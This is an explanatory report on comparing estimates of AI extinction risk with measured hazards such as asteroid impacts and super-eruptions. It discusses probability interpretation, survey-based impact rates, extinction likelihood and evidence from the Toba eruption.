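# Using well-quantified hazards such as asteroids to judge AI risk

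## What it means to compare AI risk with asteroid risk

Asteroid impact is one of the few threats to human survival with a measurable frequency. Astronomers survey the objects that orbit near Earth and calculate how often one of a given size should hit. Extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI) has never happened, so there is no record from which to calculate its frequency. People therefore often convey how large or small the AI danger is by comparing it with asteroids or another hazard with known odds, such as a very large volcanic eruption. This report calls the measured hazard the comparison hazard.

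People who compare these risks disagree about which is greater. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave his personal estimates for the next hundred years as about 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids and comets and about 1 in 10 for "unaligned artificial intelligence", which makes AI 100,000 times the greater danger. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner then at Meta, ranked the two risks the other way round. In 2024, TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* reported his estimate as under 0.01%, "or less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". The percentage doesn't establish the comparison, because 0.01% is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times Ord's asteroid figure. Someone could accept LeCun's percentage and still think AI the bigger threat.

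LeCun's own words were weaker in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), which quoted him as saying that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Ord put existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times his estimate for asteroids, so this remark allows for a much higher AI risk than the asteroid one did.

By then people were arguing about the numbers in public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post that accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that the post had over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026)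 objected that such a figure is a hunch, since nobody had measured or calculated anything. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) doubted that exchanging these estimates was a good way to start a serious conversation about AI, and pointed out that people also make predictions as small talk or to get attention. Even Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose estimate of 10–20% appears in nearly every account of the dispute, told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess".

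### Frequencies and degrees of belief

Part of the disagreement is about what a probability is. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (Stern, 2023), a data scientist's commentary on Ord's book, explains the two standard answers. On the frequency view, a fair die has a 1 in 6 chance of showing a three because threes come up in about a sixth of a long run of rolls. A frequency needs a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability for a new case. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set. Asteroids have a reference class of sorts. Stern cites Jean-Marc Salotti, who used the record of impacts on the Moon to estimate the chance of an extinction-level hit in the next century at around 1 in 300 million. That is 300 times lower than Ord's figure, so estimates can differ widely even for a hazard with a physical record.

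The other answer treats a probability as a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person is given what they know. Ord's 1 in 10 and Hubinger's estimate are both degrees of belief. The quality of such estimates is usually tested by calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If it rains on one in six of the days for which a forecaster gave a 1 in 6 chance, the forecaster is well calibrated. Nobody can run that test on human extinction. Stern concludes that there is no basis for thinking Ord's values are well calibrated, and that readers should take them as a ranking of dangers by likelihood.

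People usually want more than a ranking from these numbers, though. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reasons that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That figure is 0.001 times the world's population, so it holds only if the 0.1% can be taken literally. By the same arithmetic, eliminating all of the asteroid risk Ord estimates would save about eight thousand lives in expectation.

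Shendruk objects that the odds of dying in a plane crash come from over 100 years of aviation data, while extinction by AI has no equivalent baseline. She is right about the frequencies, but the lack of a baseline doesn't show that the chance is small. In *Munk AI debate* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asks readers to imagine that astronomers see a fleet of alien spaceships drawing closer to Earth each year. Nobody could offer a validated model of the danger, but it would still be wrong to call it "obviously negligible". The analogy doesn't help anyone choose between 1% and 50%, though. Without a base rate, any estimate has to rest on arguments that people can dispute.

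### Four uses of a comparison hazard

Someone who sets AI beside asteroids may be doing any of four jobs, and they ask very different things of the evidence.

The least demanding use of the comparison is as a yardstick, to convey how small or large a number is. Asteroids need not resemble AI for this, but the speaker must already have a separate estimate of AI risk, and the audience must have a roughly correct sense of the asteroid risk. LeCun's remark does badly on the second condition. Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, paraphrases him as making the same argument at the Munk Debate, a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, that the risk from AI is as small as that of an asteroid wiping us out. According to a comment under von Wendt's post, the physicist Max Tegmark, on the opposing side, put the asteroid risk at 1 in 100 million, with no time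 period given. Ord's estimate is 1 in a million and Salotti's is 1 in 300 million, so the highest of the three figures is 300 times the lowest.

A second way to use the asteroid rate is as evidence for the AI estimate itself. On this reasoning, asteroids show that events that wipe out humanity are very rare, so extinction by AI must be rare as well. This requires asteroids and AI to belong to the same reference class, and it is hard to see why they would, since people build AI and keep changing it, while asteroids arrive whatever people do. The closest relevant precedent Byrnes can think of is that species on Earth have sometimes wiped each other out, and he considers even that a shaky basis for a model.

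Ranking sits between these two. Coxon was ranking when he wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger", and so was Ord when he drew up his table. A ranking requires that both numbers describe the same kind of outcome over the same period, and that the likely errors are smaller than the gap. Ord said each of his estimates could easily be a factor of 3 too high or too low. A forum post by MichaelA (2020), *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, calls that surprisingly precise and suggests that uncertainty about whole orders of magnitude (factors of ten) may be more fitting. Even if Ord's asteroid figure were a hundred times higher and his AI figure a hundred times lower, AI would still be ten times the greater risk, so errors of that size would not change his order. But someone like LeCun rejects the reasoning behind the 1 in 10 altogether, and better asteroid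 data would not settle that disagreement. A ranking by size is also not enough to decide where to put effort because, as MichaelA notes, Ord's figures leave out how tractable each problem is and how many people already work on it.

The last use of the comparison is to set a standard for how much risk is acceptable. Axios observed that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Such a standard works only if people have really accepted the comparison hazard at its present level, and on terms that also apply to AI. Planes, drugs and reactors fit fairly well, because regulators license them and can refuse. Asteroids fit less well, because nobody ever agreed to that risk and governments spend money to reduce it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has nonetheless argued for an asteroid-based standard for AI. A standard can be useful even when the risk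 estimate is very vague. Someone who thinks the danger lies somewhere between 1% and 50% can't rank it precisely against other hazards, but knows that it is far above what any airline regulator would allow.

### Matching the two sides

Whatever the comparison is for, the AI and asteroid risk estimates have to cover the same outcome, period and exposed population, and make the same assumption about preventive action.

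Estimates of asteroid risk can refer to very different outcomes. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* that objects more than 140 metres across, large enough to devastate a region, hit Earth about 0.000091 times a year. That is nearly 1% per century, some 9,000 times Ord's figure, because humanity would survive almost all such impacts. In discussions of AI risk, "doom" can likewise mean that everyone dies, that civilisation collapses or that people lose control of society.

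The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. Ord's term "existential catastrophe" is broader. It means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction but also a collapse or dystopia from which there is no recovery. This breadth matters more for AI than for asteroids, because there is no obvious way for an asteroid to cause a permanent dystopia. MichaelA adds that Ord never says exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. It might mean only systems that seize power against their operators' wishes, or it might include systems that obey a malicious owner.

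Under these definitions, no one can consistently think extinction is more likely than catastrophe, because any event that kills everyone also kills a tenth of humanity. Harford reports on a project in which AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people by 2050 at under 5%. Hubinger puts the chance that it kills everyone within ten years at over 10%. The forecasters and Hubinger disagree by more than the two percentages suggest, because Hubinger gives the higher number to a worse outcome over a shorter time.

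An annual chance *p* is equivalent to a chance per century of 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is one minus the probability of getting through all hundred years without the event. For the 140-metre asteroid, that is 1 − (1 − 0.000091)¹⁰⁰, which is about 0.0091, or roughly 1 in 110. Multiplying the annual chance by a hundred gives almost the same answer, but this shortcut is accurate only when the numbers are small. For example, a 10% chance per decade over ten decades gives a total chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, whereas simple multiplication would give 100%.

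Hubinger's 10% and Ord's 10% are different estimates, because Hubinger's covers a decade and Ord's a century. At a constant rate, Ord's would amount to only about 1% per decade. A constant rate is a large assumption. It suits asteroids, but many people who worry about AI expect the danger to be concentrated around the years when AI first surpasses humans, and on that view no formula can convert a risk per century into a risk per decade. It is also easy to misstate the period an estimate covers. Shendruk, while criticising the numbers, changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which more than doubles the yearly risk Hubinger was describing.

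An assumption of preventive action is harder to spot because speakers rarely state it. In an interview with The Hub (2023) before the Munk Debate, LeCun compared making AI safe to making turbojets safe, and said that if people found no safe way to build it, they wouldn't build it. His low number is the risk that remains after prevention, assuming the prevention works. His opponents were arguing that people must acknowledge the danger to prevent it. Byrnes compares this to fire in a city. An outside observer can say that fires rarely spread from house to house, but the fire chief, whose work stops them from spreading, has to treat the possibility as extremely serious.

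Asteroid figures usually describe the risk before prevention. The rate for 140-metre objects assumes that nobody intervenes, yet in 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft shifted the orbit of a small asteroid moon, and with years of warning a similar mission might deflect an asteroid headed for Earth. Comparing AI risk after prevention with asteroid risk before it therefore makes AI look safer relative to asteroids than it should. The asteroid rate also counts objects that surveys have already found, none of which has a meaningful chance of hitting Earth. Nugent and colleagues calculate that excluding them would lower the rate by 38% to 55%.

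The last check is who is exposed, because a comparison can be true and still mislead if the two risks differ in this. The headline result of Nugent and colleagues is that an asteroid over 140 metres is more likely to hit Earth than lightning is to strike a given individual. Their data support this. Over a 71-year life, the world average, the chance of such an impact is about 1 in 155. Lightning strikes about 277 people a year in a United States population of 320 million, so each person's lifetime chance of being struck is about 1 in 16,000, roughly a hundredth of the chance of an impact.

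A reader could easily conclude that asteroids are the greater personal danger. But one side of the comparison concerns a whole planet and the other a single person. Put both on the planet's footing and lightning wins without a contest, since it strikes someone in the United States about every 32 hours. For the individual's footing, suppose that the impact killed a million people, a severe result for an object near the 140-metre threshold. Any one person's lifetime chance of dying that way would be about 1 in 1.3 million, against 1 in 160,000 for death by lightning. (The sum leaves out the rare giant impacts, which would raise the asteroid figure.)

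Nugent and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and chose it deliberately. They wanted to tell people how likely they are to be alive for an impact anywhere on Earth, an event most of humanity would hear about and many would watch. The comparison is fair for that question, but it would be a poor guide to which danger is more likely to kill the reader. This problem doesn't arise with extinction alone, because an event that kills everyone gives each person alive the same chance of dying as the species has of ending. It does arise when someone compares the chance of extinction by AI with a passenger's chance of dying on a plane, because that comparison counts the death of one traveller and the death of everyone as equivalent.

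## How the asteroid figure is worked out

No asteroid a kilometre across has hit Earth in recorded history, so astronomers derive the impact rate from the objects that could hit. The next step, estimating the chance of human extinction from that rate, is far less certain.

### Counting objects that nobody has found

Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them within 1.3 times Earth's distance from the Sun. The European Space Agency's *Newsletter February 2026* lists 40,792 known near-Earth asteroids and 124 comets. Astronomers use an object's orbit and apparent brightness to calculate its absolute magnitude, *H*, which is the brightness it would have at a standard distance from the Sun and the observer. A lower *H* means a brighter object.

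The catalogue is incomplete in a lopsided way, because faint objects and those on awkward orbits are easier to miss. To correct for this, astronomers work out how likely the telescopes were to notice an object if it existed. Tricarico (2016), in *The near-Earth asteroid population from two decades of observations*, simulated about a million orbits over two decades. He checked each one, night by night, against where nine surveys had pointed their telescopes and how faint an object they could detect. If the chance of detecting an object on night *j* is η*ⱼ*, the chance that the surveys caught it at least once is

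*C* = 1 − (1 − η₁)(1 − η₂)(1 − η₃)…

The completeness of a search is the chance that it would have detected a given object at least once. If an object has a 20% chance of detection on each of five nights, the completeness is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If surveys have found 67 objects on orbits like that, there are probably about 100 in all. Tricarico estimated a total of 920 ± 10 asteroids brighter than *H* = 17.75, the usual stand-in for a diameter of 1 km. He used observations up to August 2014, and the orbits of the large asteroids found over the next 18 months closely matched his model.

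Brightness alone doesn't give size, because a small pale object can look as bright as a large dark one. The missing quantity is albedo, the share of sunlight that the surface reflects. For an albedo *p*, the diameter in kilometres is

*D* = 1329 × 10^(−*H*/5) / √*p*

An asteroid with *H* = 22 and an albedo of 0.14 is 141 metres across, which is why astronomers often use *H* = 22 as the cut-off for 140-metre objects. But an equally bright asteroid with an albedo of 0.03 would be about 305 metres across and have ten times the volume.

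*NEOMOD 3* (Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, 2024) takes its albedos from WISE, a NASA space telescope that surveyed the sky in infrared light in 2010. Dark objects absorb more sunlight and give it off as heat, so an infrared telescope detects them about as easily as pale ones. A visible-light survey misses more of them. In an example from the paper, dark asteroids make up a quarter of the population but only 2.5% of what such a survey finds down to a given brightness. WISE detected only 428 near-Earth objects while it was cold enough for these measurements, so *NEOMOD 3* combines the WISE albedos with over 15,000 detections by the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona.

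There are an estimated 830 ± 60 near-Earth objects over 1 km across and 20,000 ± 2,000 over 140 metres. Those ranges don't account for astronomers' continuing revisions to the brightness values in the official catalogue. Between October 2022 and March 2023, such revisions cut the number of known objects brighter than magnitude 17.75 by 49.

NASA's totals are higher. *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (NASA, 2025) gives 874 known asteroids over 1 km with about 50 left to find, and 11,373 over 140 metres with about 14,000 left. The 874 already found exceed Nesvorný and colleagues' central estimate of how many exist. This is probably because of how size is defined. NASA's total of 924 almost exactly matches Tricarico's count of objects brighter than magnitude 17.75, some of which will be pale objects less than a kilometre across. For the 140-metre class, The Washington Times (2026) reported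 that NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, put the total at roughly 25,000, of which the agency had located about 40%. Estimates for this class differ by about a quarter, which is small compared with the disagreements later in the calculation.

### From a count to an impact rate

To turn the count into a rate, astronomers multiply it by the chance that any one object hits Earth in a given year. Nugent and colleagues found that chance by simulation. Six undergraduates generated 5 million imaginary objects with realistic orbits and used a NASA trajectory service to follow each of them for 150 years, which took about 780 hours of computing. Three of the objects hit Earth in a total of 750 million object-years, which is a chance of 4 in a billion per object per year. Multiplying that by an estimated 22,800 objects gives a rate of 0.000091 impacts a year for 140-metre objects.

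The estimate is based on only three impacts. Nugent and colleagues show that two or four would have given 0.00006 or 0.00012 impacts a year, but chance could easily have changed the count by more than one. By the standard formula for rare events, a count of three is compatible (at 95% confidence) with a true average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, which widens the range to between about 0.00002 and 0.00027 impacts a year.

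Most other methods give a lower chance per object. Nesvorný and colleagues use about 2.1 in a billion per year at *H* = 20, and slightly more for fainter objects. *Apophis source population and Earth encounter frequency of Apophis-like bodies* (2026) cites an earlier value of 1.66 in a billion for objects over about 420 metres, and its own value is about 9% higher. But Tricarico also got about 4 in a billion, so the luck of three hits may not fully explain the difference. For 140-metre objects, Nesvorný and colleagues get 42 to 52 impacts per million years, about half the rate that Nugent and colleagues found. At that rate, the chance of such an impact is nearer to 0.5% per century than to 1%.

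| Diameter | Estimated number | Found by August 2025 | Average time between impacts | Long-run chance per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 140 m | 20,000 ± 2,000 | 11,373 | 19,000–24,000 years | about 1 in 210 |
| Over 1 km | 830 ± 60 | 874 | 570,000–660,000 years | about 1 in 6,200 |
| Over 10 km | a handful | very probably all | about 150 million years | about 1 in 1.5 million |

The estimates in the top two rows come from Nesvorný and colleagues (2024), and the counts of known objects come from NASA. The bottom row uses Ord's impact rate from *The Precipice*, as cited by Newberry (2021) in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* This row is the least certain because there are so few objects of that size. Nesvorný and colleagues' model gives about 30 impacts per billion years by objects over 5 km. Extending the trend between 1 km and 5 km out to 10 km gives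 one impact about every 180 million years, close to Ord's figure. But an earlier study by Nesvorný put the 5 km rate between 16 and 32 per billion years, so the 10 km rate must be uncertain by at least a factor of two.

Nugent and colleagues compare eight estimates of the impact rate for objects of roughly 140 metres. The estimates differ by up to a factor of 50, from 1 in 100,000 a year in 1941 to 1 in 2,000 a year in 1997, although they conclude that the rate has stayed about the same for 80 years. The three most recent estimates and one that Ernst Öpik published in 1958 are within a factor of about two of one another.

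Nesvorný and colleagues estimate the impact rate from orbits rather than past impacts, so real impacts can be used to check it. The Moon keeps its craters for a very long time, and a 1 km object leaves one about 20 km wide. When Nesvorný and colleagues converted their impact rate into a rate of crater formation, the result fell roughly midway between two rates that other researchers had derived by counting real craters. The match is loose because young lunar ground has too few craters that large for a close comparison, and a different population of asteroids may have hit the old ground.

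The model can also be checked against fireball records, because small objects hit often enough for people to record them, but it matches the records poorly. It implies that an object over 10 metres hits Earth about every 40 years, whereas the records suggest every 10. Nesvorný and colleagues call this a problem and suggest that small objects may be darker than they assumed, and therefore larger for their brightness. Tricarico's rates agree with the fireball data.

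This mismatch matters less for extinction than it seems to. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain that asteroid risk is calculable because people have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. A fourfold error at the small end would be alarming if the figure for large asteroids rested on that extrapolation alone, but astronomers can count the large objects directly, and a 10-metre rock has only a millionth of the volume of a 1 km one.

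### How surveys change the risk for this century

The rates in the table are long-run averages. They are the right odds for someone who knows how many asteroids there are but not where any of them is. Once observers have an asteroid's orbit, they can usually calculate its path for the next century, and no known large asteroid is on course to hit Earth in that time. The risk for the coming century therefore comes almost entirely from undiscovered asteroids. The long-run rate doesn't change, because over millions of years orbits shift and new objects arrive from the asteroid belt.

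Newberry gives Ord's figures on both bases. For asteroids between 1 and 10 km, the chance of an impact per century falls from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 120,000. For those over 10 km, it falls from 1 in 1.5 million to 1 in 150 million.

The 1 in 120,000 figure is easy to reproduce. By NASA's count, about 50 of 924 kilometre-sized asteroids, or roughly 5%, remain unfound. Multiplying that share by the long-run chance of 1 in 6,200 gives about 1 in 115,000. The 1 in 150 million figure covers near-Earth asteroids over 10 km. Surveys have very probably found all of them, in which case the risk from them this century is practically zero. Newberry attributes the remaining risk to doubt about the population model. The figure is therefore an allowance for model error, the chance that the calculation behind an estimate is itself wrong, and someone had to choose its size.

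Surveys have found only about half of the 140-metre objects. Readly's *A new study suggests we’re safe from big impacts* (2023) describes work led by Oscar Fuentes-Muñoz, who extended the forecast for known kilometre-sized asteroids from a century to a thousand years and found an impact unlikely throughout. Phil Bland, an asteroid expert at Curtin University, pointed out that the forecast excludes the 5% of kilometre-sized asteroids not yet discovered, as well as comets, "which we'll never be able to constrain".

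Comets are a gap in the search, because those on very long orbits spend nearly all their time too far from the Sun to be seen. Nugent and colleagues note that they can also arrive at three times the speed of an asteroid, which means nine times the energy for the same mass. Ord puts the chance of a catastrophic comet impact at about 1 in 120,000 per century. That is as large as the remaining risk from asteroids of 1 to 10 km, and much harder to reduce by searching.

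The surveys have also changed the risk to an individual. In 1994 the astronomers Clark Chapman and David Morrison put a person's lifetime chance of dying in an impact at about 1 in 20,000. By 2008 Alan Harris, another asteroid specialist, had it down to about 1 in 700,000. Some rough arithmetic lands near both numbers. NASA estimated in 1992 that an object of 1 to 10 km could kill a quarter of the world's population. If one hits every 500,000 years, a person who lives for 71 years has a chance of 71 ÷ 500,000 ÷ 4, or about 1 in 28,000, of being killed by it. With Ord's later figure of 1 in 120,000 per century, the answer becomes about 1 in 680,000. (This leaves out comets and small impacts.)

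By this calculation, the risk fell so far because observers found most of the big asteroids and saw that they would miss Earth, not because asteroids became rarer. Anyone who still compares AI risk with the 1994 figure overstates the asteroid danger by a factor of about 35.

The public could watch the stated chance of impact change from week to week for asteroid 2024 YR4, which is about 60 metres across. A telescope in Chile discovered it in late 2024, and early calculations showed that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. Two days after the chance passed 1%, the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first formal warning, alerting the UN's space office, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). In February the chance peaked at 3.1%, according to Particle.news' *NASA Rules Out 2032 Lunar Impact From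 Asteroid 2024 YR4*, and within days it had dropped to almost nothing. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* says that the object was briefly the most dangerous asteroid discovered in the last 20 years.

The asteroid hadn't changed course. At first, astronomers could tell only that on that day it would be somewhere along a very long, thin stretch of space that included Earth. If we assume, as a simplification, that every position along the stretch was equally likely, the chance of impact is Earth's diameter divided by the stretch's length. A 3.1% chance then corresponds to a length of about 410,000 km, a little more than the distance to the Moon. New observations shortened the stretch, so the chance rose while Earth remained inside it and fell sharply once Earth lay outside. Apophis, an asteroid almost 300 metres across, caused similar alarm in 2004, when astronomers could not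 at first rule out an impact in 2029, as the National Academies recount.

The Moon stayed within 2024 YR4's range of possible positions for another year, with a 4.3% chance of being hit. The James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid on 18 and 26 February 2026, and on 5 March NASA (2026) ruled out a lunar impact as well. NASA now expects the asteroid to pass about 21,200 km from the Moon's surface. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) reports that the new orbit also rules out a collision with Earth in the next 100 years.

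Unlike the rates in the table, the 3.1% for 2024 YR4 was a degree of belief about whether a single object would hit Earth. Astronomers calculated it from measurements of the asteroid's orbit and replaced it when they had better ones. People who put AI risk at 10% have no comparable measurements to calculate from.

### From impact to extinction

Everything so far concerns impacts. Calculating the chance of extinction also requires an estimate of how likely an impact is to kill everyone, and there are no past human extinctions to count.

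A large enough impact could kill people far beyond the reach of its blast by blocking sunlight. It would throw dust high into the atmosphere, and debris falling back could start fires across several continents, adding soot. In some cases the dust alone could block enough light to stop photosynthesis. Whether people far from the crater then starved would depend on how long the darkness lasted, how much food they had stored and whether anyone could still farm or fish. Researchers model these effects, but as Nugent and colleagues explain, they can test the models only against proxies such as ancient impacts, volcanic eruptions and nuclear weapons tests.

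The best evidence is the asteroid, roughly 10 km across, that probably killed off the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Works in Progress' *Asteroid spotting* (2021) quotes Ord as saying that humans might survive another one like it, but that there is "clearly a serious risk of our extinction", since last time every land vertebrate over five kilograms died. Newberry is more doubtful, because scientists don't agree that even a very large impact would wipe out a species that lives in so many environments and has so much technology. He assumes that an object of 10 km or more would have at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction.

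With that assumption, it is possible to follow one case from the impact rate to extinction.

| Factor | Value | Source | Measured or judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per century that an asteroid over 10 km hits Earth | 1 in 1.5 million | Ord, cited by Newberry | Measured, from the record of past impacts |
| Share of that risk left after the surveys | 1 in 100 | Ratio of Ord's two figures | Partly measured, but the remainder is judged |
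| Chance that the impact kills everyone | 1 in 100 | Newberry | Judged |
| Chance of extinction this century | 1 in 15 billion | Product of the three | |

Someone who thinks such an impact would certainly kill everyone would put 1 in the third row, making the answer 1 in 150 million. This factor is easy to drop by accident. Newberry introduces the 1% but later describes Ord's 1 in 150 million as the risk of extinction, when it is the risk of an impact, so his estimate of the expected loss of future lives is a hundred times too high.

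The example also leaves out smaller asteroids and comets, which could matter more than giant asteroids. If an asteroid of 1 to 10 km had even a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity, asteroids of that size would add a risk of 1 in 120 million per century, over a hundred times the total in the table. This helps explain Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids and comets together. His two risks of 1 in 120,000 add up to 1 in 60,000. If they supply nearly all of his total, about 6% of those impacts would have to end in existential catastrophe, in Ord's broad sense, and crater counts can't be used to check that percentage.

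Jean-Marc Salotti judges this step very differently in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact* (2022). He considers an object 100 km across, with ten times the width and about a thousand times the volume of the one that killed the dinosaurs. He puts the chance of such an impact in the next billion years at between 0.03 and 0.3, or between about 1 in 330 million and 1 in 30 million per century. The 1 in 300 million that Stern quotes from him is close to the bottom of that range. Salotti expects that people would usually see a giant asteroid coming early enough to settle on other planets. He thinks giant long-period comets could be the greatest threat, and for those he calculates a chance of 2.2 in a trillion over the next hundred years.

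That is about 450,000 times lower than Ord's estimate. Some of the gap comes from Ord's broader definition, but most of it must come from different assumptions about how large an impact humanity could survive. Calling extinction from another cause "less likely than an asteroid" could therefore mean almost any probability below one in a million.

Ranking AI against asteroids is much safer, because the risk of extinction from an impact can't exceed the chance of the impact itself, however pessimistic someone is about dust and famine. Even if every asteroid or comet over 1 km were certain to wipe out humanity, Ord's figures would put the risk at about 1 in 60,000 this century. Half of that risk comes from comets, and it is the only part that surveys have not measured well. A person who puts AI risk at 1% can therefore rank it above asteroids without settling the disagreement between Ord and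 Salotti, although this doesn't test whether the 1% is right.

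## The supervolcano figure and what human survival adds to it

Ord put the risk from supervolcanic eruptions at about 1 in 10,000 for this century, a hundred times his figure for asteroids and comets. Astronomers can count the objects that might hit Earth, but geologists have to estimate the rate of eruptions from what past ones left in the ground and in polar ice, and much of that evidence has disappeared.

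### How often super-eruptions happen

Volcanologists grade explosive eruptions by the mass of material thrown out. Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, use the scale

*M* = log₁₀(erupted mass in kilograms) − 7

so each whole step is a factor of ten. Pinatubo in the Philippines reached 6.1 in 1991, and Tambora in Indonesia reached 7.0 in 1815. A super-eruption has a magnitude of 8 or more, which means at least a trillion tonnes of material. Toba, on the Indonesian island of Sumatra, erupted about 74,000 years ago with an estimated magnitude of 9.1, a thousand times the mass of Pinatubo.

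Dividing the number of known eruptions by the number of years would underestimate the eruption rate, because many older eruptions are missing from the record. Erosion removes their deposits, and later material buries them. Rougier and colleagues had a database of 1,379 eruptions from the past 100,000 years. To find where the gaps begin, they plotted the running total of eruptions in each size class against time. The plot is a straight line if volcanoes erupt at a steady rate and no eruptions are missing. For most classes, the line bent within the past few thousand years, and they discarded everything older than the bend. Above magnitude 7.5 there were too few eruptions for this method, so they kept the full 100,000 years and allowed for missing eruptions.

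The analysis also had to account for rounding in the eruption database. For 163 of the eruptions, the database gave the lowest magnitude in the class, such as 6.0 for anything from 6.0 to 6.9, which makes large eruptions look rarer than they are.

After these corrections, the frequency of eruptions fell smoothly with size until the class from 7.5 to 8.5. That class had four eruptions, but the trend implied about twelve. Rougier and colleagues could think of no physical reason for the shortfall and concluded that up to eight eruptions have not yet been identified. They fitted a smooth curve to all the classes, which gave one super-eruption every 17,000 years on average, with a 95% interval of 5,200 to 48,000 years.

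An earlier estimate of the average time between super-eruptions was far longer, at 45,000 to 714,000 years. It used 42 eruptions from the past 36 million years. A record that long has many more gaps, and each missing eruption makes the average interval look longer than it was.

Under-recording is a good reason to distrust the older estimate, but the new one depends heavily on eruptions that nobody has found. One every 17,000 years would mean about six super-eruptions in the past 100,000 years. The database has Toba and the four between magnitude 7.5 and 8.5, some of which may fall short of magnitude 8. The other evidence for the higher rate comes from smaller eruptions, and Rougier and colleagues accept that these would be a poor guide if super-eruptions had a different mechanism. McGraw, Dallasanta and colleagues (2022) note that there has been no super-eruption for about 26,000 years, but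 this doesn't rule out the higher rate, because a gap that long would have a 22% chance of occurring even at one per 17,000 years.

Antarctic ice provides a partial check. A powerful eruption puts sulphur into the stratosphere, and some of it later settles on the polar snow as sulphate. Wolff, Burke and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years*, measured the sulphate spikes in a core from Dome C in East Antarctica. They used four eruptions of known size, including Pinatubo and Tambora, to relate the size of a spike to a magnitude. Eruptions of magnitude 6.5 or more came out at 3.4 per thousand years, against 2.75 from Rougier and colleagues, whose interval runs from 1.6 to 4.3. At magnitude 7 the two rates were almost identical, at 0.78 and 0.8. (The abstract of the ice-core paper counts only 75 eruptions of that size, which would halve the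 rate, but this is probably a slip, because the text counts 76 spikes above a higher threshold.)

The ice also showed a steady eruption rate through two glacial cycles, which supports assuming a constant rate. But the agreement is for eruptions a tenth the size of a super-eruption, and sulphate is a poor measure of the very largest. The biggest sulphate spike that could be Toba's ranks only 16th in the core. It is less than twice the size of the spike from Samalas, an Indonesian volcano that erupted less than a hundredth as much material in 1257. Either Toba released little sulphur for its size or little of it reached Dome C, and Wolff and colleagues say other deep cores are needed to find out.

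### What happened to people after Toba

The amount of sulphur matters because sulphur in the stratosphere forms tiny droplets that block sunlight and cool the surface, and this cooling could make an eruption a global disaster. According to one theory, Toba caused a volcanic winter so severe that it nearly wiped out humanity, causing a genetic bottleneck, a period when very few people were alive to pass on their genes.

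Some archaeological evidence fits a local collapse. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* describes a gap in the record of south-east Arabia between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago, with different stone tools before and after it, and suggests that Toba could have helped to wipe out the people there. But the region probably had a hostile climate for much of those 20,000 years, so the gap is weak evidence about the effects of a single eruption.

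People elsewhere seem to have survived the eruption. Clarkson, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago*, found that people lived in northern India, which is much closer to Toba than Arabia is, both before and after the eruption. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, cite similar evidence that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. They add that most great apes show no bottleneck around that time, with the possible exception of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans.

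Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that some of the climate records average over decades, so they could miss a few terrible years followed by a quick recovery. *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption* now addresses this weakness for eastern Africa, with a record fine enough to separate parts of a single year. It suggests modest cooling and a severe drought that lasted less than two years.

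Earlier simulations of super-eruptions produced global cooling of 2 to 8 °C, according to State of the Planet (2024). In *Severe Global Cooling After Volcanic Super-Eruptions?*, McGraw, DallaSanta and colleagues (2024) found that cooling would probably not exceed 1.5 °C even after the most powerful eruptions. Much of the difference comes from the assumed droplet size. For the same mass of sulphur, large droplets reflect less sunlight than small ones and fall out of the air sooner. Ice cores preserve some evidence of how much sulphur an eruption released, but none of how big the droplets were.

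The lower figure therefore depends on a quantity that nobody has measured for a super-eruption, but smaller eruptions give some reason to prefer that figure. McGraw and Polvani (2025), in *Do climate models support claims of volcanic global catastrophes?*, compared climate models with tree rings for large historical eruptions and found that the models consistently produced too much cooling. In the simulations that matched the tree rings, rainfall after an eruption was unexceptional nearly everywhere.

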